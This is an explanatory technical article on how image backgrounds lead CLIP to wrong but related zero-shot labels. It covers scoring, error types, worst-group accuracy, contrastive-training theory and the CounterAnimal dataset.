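# Background cues in CLIP's zero-shot recognition: how surroundings lead to wrong but related labels

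## How CLIP labels an image and how background can change the label

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training computer vision models on pictures paired with text, and also the name of the resulting models. A CLIP model can sort photographs into categories without having been given labelled examples of them. The user lists the candidate class names, and the model picks the one that best fits the picture. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). According to OpenAI's code page for CLIP, it matched an older classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

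CLIP compares each class name with the whole image, but the user usually cares about one object in it. The background, which here means everything outside that object, including other objects, can therefore raise the score of a wrong name. For example, in a photograph of a small canoe on a big lake, the lake fills most of the image and can have this effect.

### The scoring rule

A CLIP model has two parts. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. The two encoders are trained together on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders to make the embeddings of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairs less similar.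 This teaches the model to pick out which of the N captions came with each image.

That question does not single out an object. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that captions typically describe colour, style and background as well as the class, so an encoder that ignored the lake would discard useful evidence about which caption belongs to the picture.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is higher the more nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To classify a picture, the user writes a prompt for each class, usually something like "a photo of a canoe", and the text encoder embeds it. The model takes the cosine between the image and each prompt, multiplies it by a fixed scale, and turns the results into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

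$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\tau s_y}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here $s_y$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image $x$ and the prompt for class $y$, the sum runs over all candidate classes, and $\tau$ is the scale. The model learns $\tau$ during training, capped at 100, and OpenAI's released models multiply the cosines by 100. CLIP picks the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. A common refinement replaces each class's single text embedding with the average over 80 prompts, such as "a bad photo of a…" and "a sculpture of a…".

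Dividing one class's probability by another's gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = e^{\tau (s_a - s_b)}$$

The comparison between two names does not depend on the other classes or on anything that raises both cosines equally. Water encoded in the image embedding can therefore cause a wrong label only if it raises a wrong name's cosine relative to the right name's, and only if that wrong name is on the user's list.

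The formula also turns very small differences between cosines into large differences in probability. In OpenAI's worked example, which uses a small picture from a 100-class test set, the model assigns 65.31% to "snake" and 12.29% to "turtle". Under the softmax, those probabilities correspond to cosines that differ by only about 0.017. Because the scale is positive, it does not change which label ranks first, but it makes a narrow lead look like a confident prediction.

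### One vector for the whole picture

Most CLIP models use a vision transformer as the image encoder, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced. The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² of them, so a 224-pixel square yields 49 patches at a width of 32 and 196 at a width of 16. Each patch becomes a vector, its patch token, to which the encoder adds information about position. The encoder then puts one extra vector in front of the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. In every layer a step called self-attention lets each token draw on all the others, with weights that depend on their contents. At the end the final state of the class token stands for the whole image, and CLIP converts it to the length of the text embeddings.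 (Some CLIP models have a convolutional network, an older design, in place of the transformer. They too end in a single vector.)

The user cannot indicate to CLIP's image encoder which object matters. The image and text encoders work separately, so the image embedding is the same whether the class names describe boats, the weather or the time of day.

When a picture is divided into 49 patches, a canoe that covers 5% of it fills two or three. Those few patches can still carry a lot of weight, because self-attention is not a plain average. But the other 46 or so contribute to the same vector.

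Two papers give some direct evidence of this mixing. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) maps which image regions contribute to individual label scores. The score for "boat" came partly from the boat's surroundings, and in a picture of a cat and a dog, the score for "cat" came partly from the dog. These are single pictures, so they show the effect but not its size. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) comes closer to measuring it. As the number of objects in an image grows, the image's embedding moves farther from the text label of any one of them. With more than six to eight objects, images of random noise were about as close to those labels as the real images were.

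### A canoe on the water

The canoe comes from Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*. Their photograph shows a canoe on a large stretch of water. They gave it to a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, and water-related classes scored higher than "canoe". Then they cropped the picture around the canoe, which removed much of the water. The scores of the water-related classes fell, and "canoe" came out on top. The model, the prompts and the canoe were the same both times, so the change in label came from the change in what surrounded the canoe and in how much of the frame it filled. (They went on to automate the cropping.)

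A small change in cosine can change the label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the full picture has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of a canoe" and 0.27 with "a photo of a lakeshore". Multiplied by 100, these become scores of 25 and 27, so the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the lakeshore. If those were the only two candidates, the model would give the wrong label a probability of 88%. Suppose cropping then lowers the lakeshore's cosine by 0.02 and raises the canoe's by 0.02. The odds become 7.4 to 1 in favour of the canoe. A shift of just over 0.02 in the gap would have been enough to change the answer, but the model would then have favoured the canoe only slightly.

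Cosines of this size are realistic. In tests by Saranrittichai and colleagues on images with small objects, the average winning score among correctly classified pictures was between 29 and 35, which means cosines of roughly 0.3. They also classified ten random crops of each picture, each keeping at least 90% of the original width. Only about 60% of the pictures kept the same label across all ten crops. The probability of the true class averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation across crops of around 0.2. Trimming a few percent off the edge rarely changes what a person would say the picture shows, so many of CLIP's labels must win by thin margins. Background can then change the label by favoring a wrong one slightly more than the object favors the right one.

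As a rough picture, one can treat the image embedding as the sum of an object part $o$ and a background part $b$. The contest between lakeshore and canoe then depends on the sign of

$$o \cdot (t_{\text{lakeshore}} - t_{\text{canoe}}) + b \cdot (t_{\text{lakeshore}} - t_{\text{canoe}})$$

where the $t$'s are the text embeddings. The first term is presumably negative and the second positive, and the label goes wrong when the second is larger. Real encoders are not additive like this, since self-attention lets the lake alter how the network represents the canoe. Still, the sum shows why the same stretch of water can be harmless beside a large, clear canoe and decisive beside a small one.

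The second term can also have the opposite sign. In another of their examples, a tiny space shuttle is far above the ground, and cropping close to the shuttle turned a correct label into a wrong one. The ground helps to distinguish a space shuttle from a missile, because a shuttle usually launches vertically.

### Two ways for a wrong label to be related

When CLIP mislabels an image, the label is often related to the picture, and it can be related in two different ways.

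CLIP can give an object a wrong label that fits its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows an ImageNet photograph that CLIP labels "croquet ball" because of a grassy field, and an animal photograph that it labels "water snake" because of the background. These labels are scene-related, meaning they name classes that often occur in the kind of place shown, whether or not they look like the object. Labeling a canoe "lakeshore" is the same kind of error.

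A wrong label can instead name something that looks like the object. Agarwal and colleagues also show a jaguar that CLIP labels "cheetah" and a chimpanzee that it labels "siamang", a black-furred gibbon. For the chimpanzee, the model relied on the face, a reasonable feature to use, but still got the species wrong. This is fine-grained confusion, an error between classes that look alike, and removing the background would not obviously help.

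An object's appearance and its surroundings can together lead to a wrong label. Saranrittichai and colleagues show a photograph of a ship surrounded by large areas of land and sea, and standard CLIP labels it "amphibious vehicle". An amphibious vehicle looks a bit like a ship and is also found where land meets water. Cropping the image to the ship corrected the label, so the error depended on the surroundings, but they probably would not have caused it if the two vehicles had looked nothing alike.

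Suppose, with invented numbers, that the animal alone would give a jaguar picture a cosine similarity of 0.280 with "jaguar" and 0.275 with "cheetah". The odds would be about 1.6 to 1 in favor of "jaguar". If open grassland then adds 0.01 to the "cheetah" score and nothing to the "jaguar" score, the odds become about 1.6 to 1 in favor of "cheetah". Nearly all the evidence for "cheetah" still comes from the animal, but the label would have been correct without the grass, so the animal's resemblance to a cheetah and the background both contribute to the error.

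Agarwal and colleagues sort CLIP's errors by which image regions support the predicted class. They call an error background-driven if those regions lie mainly in the background. If the regions lie mainly on the object, they use a language model to check whether the predicted and true classes look alike, and if so, they count the error as fine-grained confusion. On ImageNet, they classified 9.1% of CLIP's errors as background-driven and 46.6% as fine-grained confusion. Because they check for similar-looking classes only when the regions lie mainly on the object, no error can count as both, and the jaguar on the grassland would count only as fine-grained confusion.

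### Spurious cues and worst-group accuracy

A spurious cue is a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but does not make an object a member of that class. Water is a spurious cue for canoes because it appears with them in photographs and captions, but a canoe on the roof of a car is still a canoe. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines spurious features as patterns that correlate with the target in training but are unrelated to it. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) stresses the practical consequence that the correlation may no longer hold when the pictures change.

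A spurious cue can do a lot of damage without showing up much in average accuracy, because most pictures show things where one expects them. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy: the accuracy on whichever combination of class and background the model handles worst. The usual example is Waterbirds, a test set whose makers pasted birds onto pictures of water or land. The model has only to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these results for OpenAI's CLIP:

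| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The plain average of the four cells is 87.0%. The worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, for waterbirds on land, which is 18.2 points lower than for waterbirds on water. Background doesn't account for all of the weakness in that cell, though. The model is more accurate on landbirds with the wrong background (90.5%) than on waterbirds with the right one (88.3%), so it seems to lean towards "landbird" in general.

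The figure also depends a good deal on the model. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 83.6% for a large CLIP vision transformer and 72.9% for a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. On UrbanCars, a similar test with vehicles, the same models reach 87.2% and 64.8%.

### How much of the error comes from background?

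Researchers agree that background can change a label, as the canoe example shows, but they disagree about how many of CLIP's errors it explains, partly because they measure different things.

Wang and colleagues sorted animal photographs by background and compared CLIP's accuracy on easy and hard backgrounds. Accuracy on polar bears, for instance, fell from 97.62% on snow to 70.91% on grass. Across the CLIP models they tested, accuracy fell by between 9.39 and 30.18 points, which they attributed to reliance on background. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the same photographs, and the accuracy gap between easy and hard backgrounds shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that background was not the only cause. When they instead kept the background and gave a CLIP variant the object's outline as an extra input, the gap shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2. Agarwal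 and colleagues, also using these photographs, classed just 6.7% of the errors as background-driven.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. A gap between two sets of photographs reflects every difference between them, including pose and distance, so it probably overstates the effect of background. Counting only the errors supported mainly by the background probably understates the effect, because it leaves out cases like the jaguar on the grassland, where the background added just enough support to change the label. Removing the background comes closest to measuring its causal effect, but it also gives the model an unnatural picture.

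Wrong labels can also have causes other than background and look-alike classes. *From What to How* (2025) traced over 220 failure cases in CLIP models to four recurrent causes: spurious visual correlations, ambiguous class names ("crane" the bird or the machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and writing inside the image. CLIP handled spurious correlations better than conventional linear classifiers did, but it handled ambiguous names and writing much worse.

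Finally, background also helps CLIP label some images correctly, and a count of errors leaves these out. Agarwal and colleagues show an image of a water ouzel, a bird that lives along fast streams, which CLIP labels correctly based on the water around it. Without the water, CLIP might well get the label wrong. Removing background could therefore raise CLIP's accuracy by much less than the number of errors it causes would suggest.

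## Theory: why contrastive training ties backgrounds to class names

The lake in a photo of a canoe can make CLIP more likely to choose the label "lakeshore" only if CLIP has learned to place images of lakes close to that name. Theoretical work traces this association to the training data, in which some objects and surroundings appear together much more often than by chance, and to a training objective that rewards the encoders for using anything that helps match an image to its caption. Theorists agree on this explanation but disagree about whether contrastive training is any more robust to such associations than ordinary training on labels. The answer depends mostly on how strong the background cue is and on what the captions describe.

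### Splitting the embedding into object and context

The canoe example treated an image embedding as a rough sum of an object part and a background part. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, turn this into an exact sum by adding two more terms. For an image $i$ with object $x$ and context $z$, they write

$$f(i) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x,z) + \eta$$

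They first shift all embeddings so that the average over the dataset is zero. Then $e(x)$ is the average embedding of all images that contain object $x$, and $e(z)$ is the average embedding of all images with context $z$. The interaction $r(x,z)$ is the average embedding of images with both $x$ and $z$, minus $e(x)$ and $e(z)$. The residual $\eta$ is the difference between one image's embedding and the average embedding of images with the same object and context.

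A class's score is, up to scaling, the inner product of the image embedding with the class's text embedding $t_c$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$S_c = e(x)\cdot t_c + e(z)\cdot t_c + r(x,z)\cdot t_c + \eta\cdot t_c$$

The second term depends only on the context, so it can favour a class that is not in the picture. Peng and colleagues show that images of a background alone produce high scores for some ImageNet classes.

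Now suppose an object $x$ appears in a context $z'$ where the model has rarely seen it, and where another class $x'$ is usual. Subtracting the score of $x'$ from the score of $x$, and leaving out the interaction and the residual, gives the margin:

$$\delta \approx e(x)\cdot(t_x - t_{x'}) \;-\; e(z')\cdot(t_{x'} - t_x)$$

As in the canoe example, the margin turns negative when the second term (the context's lead for its usual class) is larger than the first (the object's lead for its own name).

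Peng and colleagues argue that the interaction term supports the right name when object and context often occurred together in training, and stays close to zero for an unfamiliar pairing. An unusual setting would then remove this support while the context itself favours a wrong name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cow in an image gives "cow" a lead of 0.030 over "sea lion". In a pasture, the context adds 0.020 and the interaction 0.010, for a margin of 0.060. On a beach, the interaction falls to zero and the sand gives "sea lion" a lead of 0.035. The margin for "cow" is then −0.005, which at CLIP's usual scale of 100 means odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of "sea lion".

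The term $e(x)$ is an average over all images that contain the object, so it can include effects of the context as well as the object. If most canoes in the data float on water, for example, the canoe average includes water. Peng and colleagues offer a proof that the four parts are orthogonal, meaning that they do not overlap. But the proof assumes that the context effects average to zero among the images of any one object, which generally requires objects and contexts to occur independently. Co-occurrence bias breaks that independence. The four terms still add up to the embedding, so the formula for the score holds, but it separates the effects of object and context less cleanly than the notation suggests.

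### How frequent pairs become linked

For a photograph with the caption "a canoe on a lake", a training step moves the whole image embedding towards the caption's embedding. The part that represents the lake therefore moves towards the text for "canoe" as well as the text for "lake".

Other photographs can undo this. If the batch also contains a swan on a lake, "a canoe on a lake" is a wrong caption for that image, and training pushes the lake part away from "canoe" again. But when most photographs of lakes also show canoes, such counterexamples are rare, and the lake part still moves towards "canoe" overall. Peng and colleagues derive this from the gradient of the contrastive loss, which determines how each training step moves the embeddings. By the same argument, the text embedding of "canoe" moves towards images of lakes, and the interaction terms for the pair grow.

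They measure how strongly an object and a context go together with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(x,z) = \log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a canoe and one in 100 shows a lake. If the two were unrelated, one image in a million would show both. If one in 20,000 does, the pair is 50 times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. A PMI of zero means that the two occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

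Peng and colleagues also give an argument from information theory, which is weaker than the gradient argument. In an appendix, they treat the contrastive loss as a bound on the mutual information between objects and scenes, which is the average PMI over all pairs, and conclude that training maximises it. But this mutual information is a property of the photographs, so training cannot change it. Contrastive training can raise the mutual information between image and caption embeddings, which is closer to what the paper's main text describes. That supports only An and colleagues' milder point that ignoring the context discards evidence about the caption. The gradient argument is also a sketch, because it assumes that training can move the object part and the context part independently, when a real encoder computes both with the same weights.

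As a check on real photographs, Peng and colleagues used COCO-GB, a set of everyday pictures with equal numbers of men and women. Here the label is the person's gender, and the context is the objects around the person. The gap in CLIP's accuracy between women and men varied from one surrounding object to another, and it correlated with how strongly each object goes with each gender. That pattern was similar in COCO, the source of the photographs, and in LAION-2B, the web dataset of over 2.3 billion image-text pairs on which the models had trained. The overall accuracies, from the smallest model to the largest, were:

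| CLIP model | Women | Men | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 83.2% | 89.2% | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6% | 91.8% | 6.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.5% | 91.6% | 1.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 93.4% | 92.0% | −1.4 |

The correlation fits the theory, but the table fits it less well. All four models learned from the same dataset, so the PMI between each object and gender is the same for all of them, yet the gap nearly disappears in the third model and changes sign in the fourth. Co-occurrence may determine the direction of a model's bias, but something else strongly affects its size.

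### Word pairs in the training captions

Qu and Xie (2025) ran a larger test of the link in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They calculated the PMI of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs, using the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. They then used an image generator to create 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet object with something that is not an ImageNet class. Finally, they tested whether a CLIP model trained on the same 400 million pairs could identify the ImageNet object in each picture.

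Accuracy rose with the PMI of the two words. The correlation was 0.97, presumably calculated from averages over many pictures, since CLIP's answer to any single picture is either right or wrong. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Even common objects were harder to recognise in unusual combinations. PMI corrects for how common each word is, so the result does not just reflect CLIP's known weakness on rare objects.

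Image generators may draw odd combinations badly, which could produce the same pattern. Qu and Xie therefore also edited real ImageNet photographs, pasting a picture of a second object at a random place and covering at most 10% of the image. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the accuracy gap to 10 points, but both remained substantial. This experiment is the more convincing of the two because the original object looked the same whatever was pasted in, unless the pasted picture covered part of it.

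Neither experiment shows which term in the score formula is responsible. An unfamiliar neighbour might raise the score of a wrong class that usually appears with it, which would produce a scene-related label. Or it might fail to raise the right class's score as a familiar neighbour would have, in which case CLIP could choose any label, including a look-alike.

Model size made little difference to the gap on the generated pictures, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest. This is surprising given the gender results. Perhaps a larger encoder easily separates a person from nearby objects but still relies on familiar objects nearby to recognise harder classes. Nobody seems to have tested this. Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on new photographs of that kind to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated pictures, so the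 model had not learned a general way to ignore unfamiliar objects nearby.

### A theorem with two features

Wang and colleagues, whose CounterAnimal dataset groups animal photographs by background, also prove that under certain conditions contrastive training must produce a model that fails when the background is misleading. They start from a simplified model that Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used to argue nearly the opposite in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*.

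In this model there are two classes, say cows and camels, and two backgrounds, grass and sand. Two numbers describe a picture completely:

- The object feature $u$ has mean +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and variance $\sigma_o^2$.
- The background feature $v$ has mean $+\mu$ on grass and $-\mu$ on sand, and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The number $\mu$ is the strength of the background, on a scale where the strength of the object is 1.

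In training, the background matches the class with probability $p$. The pictures and captions both contain these two features. Both encoders are linear, so they can only take weighted sums of their inputs, and the loss is a simplified contrastive loss without the softmax.

Under these assumptions one can write down what the trained model computes. The similarity between an image and a text is a sum over all pairs of an image feature and a text feature, and the weight on each pair is the average product of the two in the training data. If grass and "cow" go together in training, then the weight that connects grass in the image to "cow" in the text is large. For a prompt that names a class and no background, with $c = +1$ for cow and $c = -1$ for camel, the score is proportional to

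$$S_c = c\,\left[(1+\sigma_o^2)\,u + \mu(2p-1)\,v\right]$$

The second term ties the background to the class name. It is zero only if $p$ is one half, meaning cows and camels are equally common on both backgrounds.

The theorem assumes that the background varies less than the object, that $p$ is close to 1, that there is a great deal of training data and an even larger number of input dimensions, and that the background is strong: $\mu \geq (\sigma_o^2+2)/2$. Then, with high probability, the model's error on pictures where background and class conflict is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, and its accuracy on pictures where they agree is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$, apart from corrections that vanish as the data grow. Here $\Phi(k)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $k$, and

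$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\sigma_o^2+2-2\mu p}{D}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_o^2}{D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}$$

With an object variance of 1, a background strength of 2 (above the required 1.5), a background standard deviation of 0.5 and $p$ practically equal to 1, we get $D = \sqrt{4+2.25} = 2.5$, so $\kappa_1 = -1/2.5 = -0.4$ and $\kappa_2 = -5/2.5 = -2$. The error is at least 65.5% for a cow on sand, and the accuracy is at least 97.7% for a cow on grass.

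The formula does not quite follow from the definitions. In the proof, Wang and colleagues weight the background by $2\mu p-1$, but their definition of the data gives $\mu(2p-1)$. They also give the background feature of a conflicting picture a mean of size 1 instead of $\mu$. The differences disappear at $\mu=1$, but the theorem is about stronger backgrounds. Under their definition, the score for "cow" when the cow stands on sand averages 2 − 4 = −2, with a standard deviation of √5. The error rate for a cow on sand is then about 81%, and the accuracy for a cow on grass is 99.6%. For these values, correcting the proof strengthens the conclusion.

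The same calculation for other background strengths, with everything else unchanged, gives:

| Background strength $\mu$ | Accuracy when background conflicts | Accuracy when background agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 87% |
| 1 | 69% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 98% |
| 2 | 19% | 99.6% |

The model drops below chance on conflicting pictures once $\mu$ exceeds √2, or about 1.41. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures keeps improving as $\mu$ grows, so the most background-dependent model would score highest on a test set in which cows stand on grass.

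### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

To test whether real networks behave this way, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which shows nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, each class appeared on its own colour 80% of the time and on one of ten other colours otherwise. In the test set, each class appeared on eight colours, apparently those assigned to the other classes. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with the contrastive loss, using prompts that named either the object alone or the object and the background colour. For comparison, they trained the image encoder on plain labels, with a new classifier on top.

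| Model and training | Familiar colours | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no fine-tuning | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, plain labels | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16, no fine-tuning | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
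| ViT-B/16, plain labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Most of the fine-tuned models scored far below the 11% expected from random guessing among nine classes, which makes sense if they were using colour to predict the class. These were full-sized networks with the real contrastive loss, so the effect does not depend on linear encoders. Naming the colour in the prompt did not help, and the vision transformer was much more accurate without it.

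In the rows without fine-tuning, the change of colour barely affected CLIP. The experiment shows that contrastive training can quickly create a dependence on background when backgrounds correlate with class names in the training data, but it can't show how much dependence the original training on web images created.

Wang and colleagues considered whether CLIP's text encoder might have encoded the captions inaccurately. They repeated the comparison on coloured digits, replacing the captions with codes that specified the digit and the colour exactly. Contrastive training and training on labels again performed about equally well. When there were two classes and the strong link between colour and class was reversed at test time, both methods were right about 50% of the time.

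### Captions that describe the object

Xue and colleagues set the background strength to 1, the same as the object's. With an object variance of 1 and an almost constant background, they find that a contrastively trained model gets 69% of the conflicting pictures right. The formula of Wang and colleagues also gives 69% for a background strength of 1. The two theorems are therefore consistent, and describe the same model on either side of the point where the background starts to outweigh the object.

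Xue and colleagues also prove a theorem about ordinary training on labels. Under their assumptions, a model trained this way classifies at most a third of the conflicting pictures correctly, because a background that hardly varies is easier to learn than an object that varies a lot. Contrastive training reaches at least 81% accuracy over all test pictures, when no method could exceed 85%. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on CLIP's errors but doesn't compare CLIP with another way of training, so their claim that the contrastive objective adds no robustness is based on their experiments.

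The advantage Xue and colleagues find comes from captions that describe how one cow differs from another. Suppose two photographs show cows on grass, one brown with long horns and one black and white. If the captions give these details, the encoders can match each photograph to its own caption only by using the cow's features, and the weight on the object feature rises from 1 to $1+\sigma_o^2$, which is 2 in this example. The weight on the background stays at about 1. If both captions say only "a cow on grass", the object loses its extra weight, and accuracy on conflicting pictures falls to chance (50%). Describing the grass in more detail changes almost nothing, because it does not weaken the association between grass and cows.

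The ColoredCOCO prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiments name the class, and sometimes the colour, but never describe what the particular object looks like. Neither do the codes in their digit experiment. According to Xue and colleagues' analysis, such captions should bring little or no benefit. Xue and colleagues also ran a test with coloured digits, in which 99.5% of the digits 0 to 4 had a blue background and 99.5% of the digits 5 to 9 had a red one. Contrastive training did better than training on labels when the captions specified which variant of the digit the picture showed, but lost much of its robustness when they did not.

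They describe a second way captions can help, which works even against a strong background. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a model may treat green as part of being a tree. But bare trees appear in the background of photographs of wolves and ski resorts. When the captions mention those trees, a contrastively trained model can learn that trees need not be green, while a model trained on labels cannot, because the labels name only the wolf or the ski resort.

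In their model of this, there are $2m$ classes, the misleading feature has strength $\alpha$, features that appear incidentally in other classes' pictures have relative strength $\beta$, and captions mention each incidental feature with probability $\pi$. Accuracy is 100% if $\pi$ exceeds the threshold below, and at most 50% if it falls short:

$$\pi^* = \frac{1}{(m-1)\,\beta^2}\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\,\alpha^2 - 1\right)$$

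With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and 202 classes, the threshold is 0.44, so captions would have to mention incidental things a little under half the time. With 80 classes, the threshold is above 1, so even complete captions would not be enough. A misleading feature twice as strong as the object is harmless here if there are enough classes and the captions are detailed enough, but it caused failure in the example with only cows and camels because no other classes supplied counterexamples.

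Experiments with real captions also support this account, but more weakly. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two captioned datasets, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with bare labels made the models less robust. Those test sets differ from ImageNet in many ways besides background, so the result supports the value of captions in general more than it supports this account of backgrounds.

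### From linear encoders to real ones

In the linear theory, the bound of Wang and colleagues holds as the amount of training data goes to infinity. Under their assumptions, then, training on more data with the same correlation would not remove the model's dependence on background. Experiments on already trained models could not establish this. Reducing the dependence requires different data, such as images of cows on beaches or captions that describe the cow.

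The theorem is much less useful for predicting how often a real CLIP model goes wrong. That rate depends heavily on $\mu$, which nobody has measured for a real model. $\mu$ probably has no single value, since it would change with how much of the frame the object fills. The theorem also covers only two classes, so it can't be used to predict which of a thousand wrong names a lake background makes more likely.

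Linear encoders also cannot discount a background. In the cow-and-camel model, sand adds the same amount to the score for "camel" whatever stands on it. A vision transformer can use self-attention to give the sand less weight when a cow is clearly visible in front of it. CLIP's real loss may encourage this, because its softmax gives more weight to the wrong captions that are hardest to rule out, while the simplified loss treats all wrong captions alike. For a canoe on a lake, the hardest captions include those about other things on lakes.

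Finally, the linear solution depends only on averages over the training data. Once the encoders are large enough to represent the features, making them larger doesn't change the solution. The theory therefore cannot explain why the gender gap on COCO-GB was 6.2 points for one model and 1.1 for another trained on the same data.

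## Natural photographs sorted by background

Theory explains how a CLIP model can learn to link snow with polar bears, but it can't predict how often the link leads to a wrong label. One way to measure this is to sort ordinary photographs by background and compare CLIP's accuracy across the groups. The best-known such test is CounterAnimal, by Wang and colleagues. Two other research teams have since re-examined its photographs, and both argue that background is not the main reason CLIP does worse when the animals are in less usual places.

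### Building CounterAnimal

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues searched it for animals that are also ImageNet classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed pictures that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame.

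CounterAnimal leaves out pictures in which the animal is small or half hidden. This makes the test cleaner but also milder, because background should matter most in those pictures. The dataset tests whether background matters even when the animal is large and in plain view.

They then sorted the remaining photographs by hand into 14 kinds of background, such as water, snow, grass, sky, tree and human (a hand holding a beetle, for example). To decide which animals and backgrounds to keep, they had a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) classify the photographs, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those on the background with the lowest became the hard group. This left 45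 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

These are some of the accuracies of the model that made the selection:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Human | 17.02% |
| Whiptail lizard | Earth | 60.64% | Human | 4.00% |
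| Water snake | Water | 68.87% | Ground | 1.23% |
| Hyena | Grass | 92.20% | Road | 82.00% |

The water snake has the largest drop of all 45 animals, and its name may be part of the reason. Water in the picture can match the word "water" in the prompt whatever the snake looks like. A classifier trained on ImageNet labels doesn't use the name, so it can't make this mistake.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds are the common ones in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger dataset from the same family as LAION-400M, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. They found 30 ostriches on the ground and none in water, and 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. For most of the 44 animals in their table, the easy background was the more common one. This supports the idea that CLIP learns to link animals with the backgrounds they often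 appear with.

Two of the exceptions suggest that the animals themselves differ between the groups. CLIP did much better on arctic foxes and ptarmigans (a kind of grouse) when they were on snow, although the search found slightly more of both on grass. Both animals are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, so those photographed on grass probably look different from those photographed on snow. ImageNet also lists "white fox" as another name for the arctic fox. The vulture photographs have a similar problem, since a vulture against the sky is usually flying and a vulture in a tree is perched.

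### Results across CLIP models

Choosing the groups by one model's failures exaggerates the drop for that model. Some groups will contain pictures that the model happens to classify well or badly, and picking its best and worst backgrounds favors these chance differences. That model's average accuracy falls by 30.18 points between the easy and hard groups, compared with 22.22 to 24.20 points for three other ViT-B/32 models trained on different data.

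The hard groups are harder for CLIP models in general. Wang and colleagues report accuracies for each class for four other CLIP models, and each model recognises at most two of the 45 animals more accurately in the hard group. If the original differences had been specific to one model, about half would have reversed in the others. The clearest reversal is the beaver, which a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognises more often on grass (85.00%) than in water (75.73%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably overfitted in this case.

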